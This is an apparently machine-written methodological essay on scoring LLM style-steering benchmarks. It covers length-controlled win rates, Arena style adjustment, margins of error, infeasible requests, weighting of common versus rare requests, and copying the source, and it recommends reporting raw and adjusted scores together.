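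The adjustment is also unreliable if a model never writes answers of the relevant length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if every answer is longer than the baseline's, there is no data on how good the model's answers would be at equal length. The equation's estimate is then an extrapolation. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers. A steering benchmark could similarly prompt a model for hard, informal text before estimating how strongly the model links difficulty to formality.

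Regression can also remove a real improvement. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval questions with different prompts and people compared its answers with a baseline. The comparison was then repeated with baseline answers similar in length to GPT-4's. The table shows how often each prompt's answers won.

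| Prompt | People, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled score | People, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues call the length-controlled score unreliable because it differs from the first column of human results by as much as 24 points. That comparison is too harsh, since the score estimates what would happen at equal length. The last column is a fairer test, and the gaps there are 2 to 10 points. But people still preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers over others of similar length 58.9% of the time, while the length-controlled score puts them slightly below the baseline, so the regression removed a real advantage along with the effect of length.

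Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, adopted a similar adjustment in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression that turns votes into ratings. They divide each difference by the two answers' total for that feature, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers are short. They acknowledge that length may correlate with quality, since a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. Arena gives a similar warning about its later adjustment for positive sentiment.

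The largest recent check gives no sign that adjusted rankings are more accurate. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, on 116 models. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 models by at least ten ranks. Among the 38 models that also appear in a broad index of capabilities, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index, compared with 0.635 for the fully adjusted ranking. The difference could be due to chance.

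Zilinskas and colleagues also show that the individual coefficients are unstable. A one-standard-deviation difference in bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting, but 11.0% higher odds when it also included length and language. Long answers tend to have more bold text, so the regression splits a shared association between the two. Difficulty and formality overlap in the same way in ordinary prose, so a steering benchmark that adjusted for several attributes at once would also have unstable coefficients.

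### When the excess is distinguishable from zero

The human average is an estimate, so the excess needs a margin of error. Suppose the writers' changes in formality have a standard deviation of 0.06, and treat the model's 0.20 as exact. The 95% interval for the excess of 0.12 depends on how many writers rewrote the passage:

| Writers | Standard error | 95% interval for the excess |
|---|---|---|
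| 3 | 0.035 | −0.03 to 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.08 to 0.16 |

With three writers, the evaluator can't rule out that the model did no worse than people. Five writers are enough to rule this out when the excess is this large, but an excess of 0.03 would take about 18.

The model's output varies as well, unless it always produces the same text. If the evaluator averages several outputs, the standard error becomes:

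SE = √(σₕ² / nₕ + σₘ² / nₘ)

Here σₕ and σₘ are the standard deviations for the writers and the model, and nₕ and nₘ are the numbers of rewrites. With ten writers and ten model outputs, and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the model, the interval widens to 0.07–0.17.

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator should average the excess within each source text before calculating the margin of error. Requests that share a source aren't independent, so treating all 2,048 requests in Chang and colleagues' benchmark as separate evidence could make the margin much too small.

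When a benchmark scores models against the best known rewrite, an unchanged model's penalty can rise, for example from 0.18 to 0.20, because someone has found a better rewrite. Benchmarks should therefore record the date of each reference rewrite and rescore old outputs whenever a better one replaces it.

### Which requests to include

The most informative requests change one attribute and name the ones that must stay the same, because any other change is then clearly a side effect. A benchmark should also include requests that change two attributes together, both in the same direction (harder and more formal) and in opposite directions (harder and less formal), and report the error on each requested attribute separately from any change in the others. It should exclude requests that the formulas make impossible, because they don't test skill.

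When nobody has shown a request to be feasible, it is better to label it and report a range of scores than to delete it or treat it as feasible. Deleting all such requests would remove many of the hardest cases, and treating them as feasible could penalize models for failing at the impossible. Suppose someone has produced an acceptable rewrite for 150 of a benchmark's 200 requests, and a model satisfies 105 of those 150. Its success rate is 70% if the other 50 requests are all impossible and 52.5% if they are all feasible.

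The model can't have satisfied any of the other 50 requests, because an acceptable rewrite would have proved that request feasible and moved it to the first group. Once any model produces such a rewrite, every other model's failure on that request counts. Until then, the benchmark can report raw side effects for the request, but not an excess over the best known rewrite.

### Common and rare requests

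Weighting requests by how often users make them can reverse a ranking. Suppose 90% of real requests follow the usual correlations and 10% go against them:

| Model | Fails common requests | Fails rare requests | Weighted by use | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| B | 15% | 20% | 15.5% | 17.5% |

Model A is better for the average user but nearly useless to the housing charity. A developer choosing one model for everyone may reasonably weight the score by use, but that score alone would not show that Model A fails on four in every five rare requests. Publishing separate failure rates for common and rare requests lets readers apply their own weights.

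Chang and colleagues give all goals equal weight. They argue that chat logs contain many requests for longer, more formal text and few for shorter, more formal text. They also tested source texts drawn in their natural proportions. Scores were similar but slightly worse, so unusual source texts don't explain the models' high error. That check doesn't cover the requests, where they found a clear difference between common and rare combinations.

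### Copying the source

A model that returns the source text unchanged gets a perfect score under any rule that measures only side effects. Subtracting the side effects that human writers produce for the same amount of change doesn't fix this, because writers who change nothing produce no side effects either.

Copying was enough to reverse a comparison in the single-attribute test by Chang and colleagues. The untrained Llama model copied 13.2% of the texts and had a mean orthogonality of 0.147. This was apparently better than the 0.160 of the version trained on steering error, which never copied. But if each copy counted as zero, the untrained model averaged 0.147 / 0.868, or about 0.169, on the texts it changed, slightly worse than the trained model. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the copied texts may have been unusually hard to rewrite.

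A benchmark should give credit for avoiding side effects only when an output achieves a minimum share of the requested change, such as half. If it excluded only exact copies, a model could change one word and pass. The benchmark should also count outputs below the minimum as failures, because dropping them would let a model improve its score by attempting only easy requests.

A scoring rule can allow for expected side effects by passing an output if it makes the requested change to within a set margin, keeps the required content, and has a side effect no more than, say, 0.05 larger than that of the best known rewrite. An unchanged copy of the input fails the first condition. The Llama model that Chang and colleagues trained only to avoid sideways movement also fails it on any request where the model barely moved the text or moved it the wrong way.

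### Objections to excusing side effects

If a tenant with an unusual need can't understand a formal notice, the notice has failed, even if most council officers would write one just as bad. This is a good argument against publishing only the model's excess over the human average. It is weaker against the excess over the best known rewrite, because if even one plain-language editor has succeeded, the model's failure counts almost in full. If nobody has succeeded, the model's raw score still shows that the tenant was badly served.

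Human-written references can also carry prejudice. Suppose writers asked to make a recommendation letter warmer tend to cut the candidate's achievements when the candidate is a woman. Subtracting their average would excuse a model for doing the same, and adding more writers would only make the estimate of that prejudice more precise. A benchmark should make no allowance for some changes, even if people usually make them, including lost facts, omitted risks and different treatment of people by sex or race. Evaluators should list these changes before they see any model's results, or they may be tempted to excuse whatever their preferred model does.

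The opposite complaint is that the best known rewrite is too strict a standard. It may come from the most skilled of 50 editors, or be a lucky draw among 128 samples, while the model under test gets one attempt. The human average is a better guide to what a single attempt should achieve.

Regression is the hardest of the four rules to justify. It needs no new rewrites, but without human rewrites it can't distinguish a correlation that is unavoidable in the language from one that the model learned. An evaluator who has only model outputs should report the raw side effects and leave the excess blank.

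### Why raw and adjusted scores belong together

A raw score and an adjusted score can support opposite conclusions about the same model. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th by raw votes and first after adjustment for length and formatting, while Mistral Medium 2508 fell from second to 28th. A reader who saw only one list couldn't tell how much the rankings depended on the adjustment. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both scores and stating what the adjustment removes, since it may remove some real quality.

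*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings both with and without adjustment for length and formatting. Ten AI agents trained chatbots from the same base model, and people compared the results with NVIDIA's own version. NVIDIA's model led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161 in the raw ratings. After adjustment, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094. The raw lead might matter to someone choosing a chatbot, because people did prefer those answers, but a researcher studying the agents' training methods may care more that adjustment nearly eliminated it.

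In a second round, the agents received people's votes and trained their models further. The adjusted rating of the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's to 35 below, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its earlier answers may have been too short to be useful, in which case the improvement is real. The adjustment may also have removed too little of the effect of length. Readers can't tell which from the adjusted rating alone, but reporting the answer lengths beside it at least alerts them to the question.

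For the passage in the opening example, a full report would give the raw rise in formality (0.20), the average for ten writers (0.08, with a margin of 0.04), the figure for the best known rewrite (0.02), and the share of the requested change that the model delivered. If another request asks for a harder text, and both the model and the writers raise formality by 0.30, the excess over the writers would be zero. That is a better score than the 0.12 in the first case, but the user would get a text further from what they wanted.
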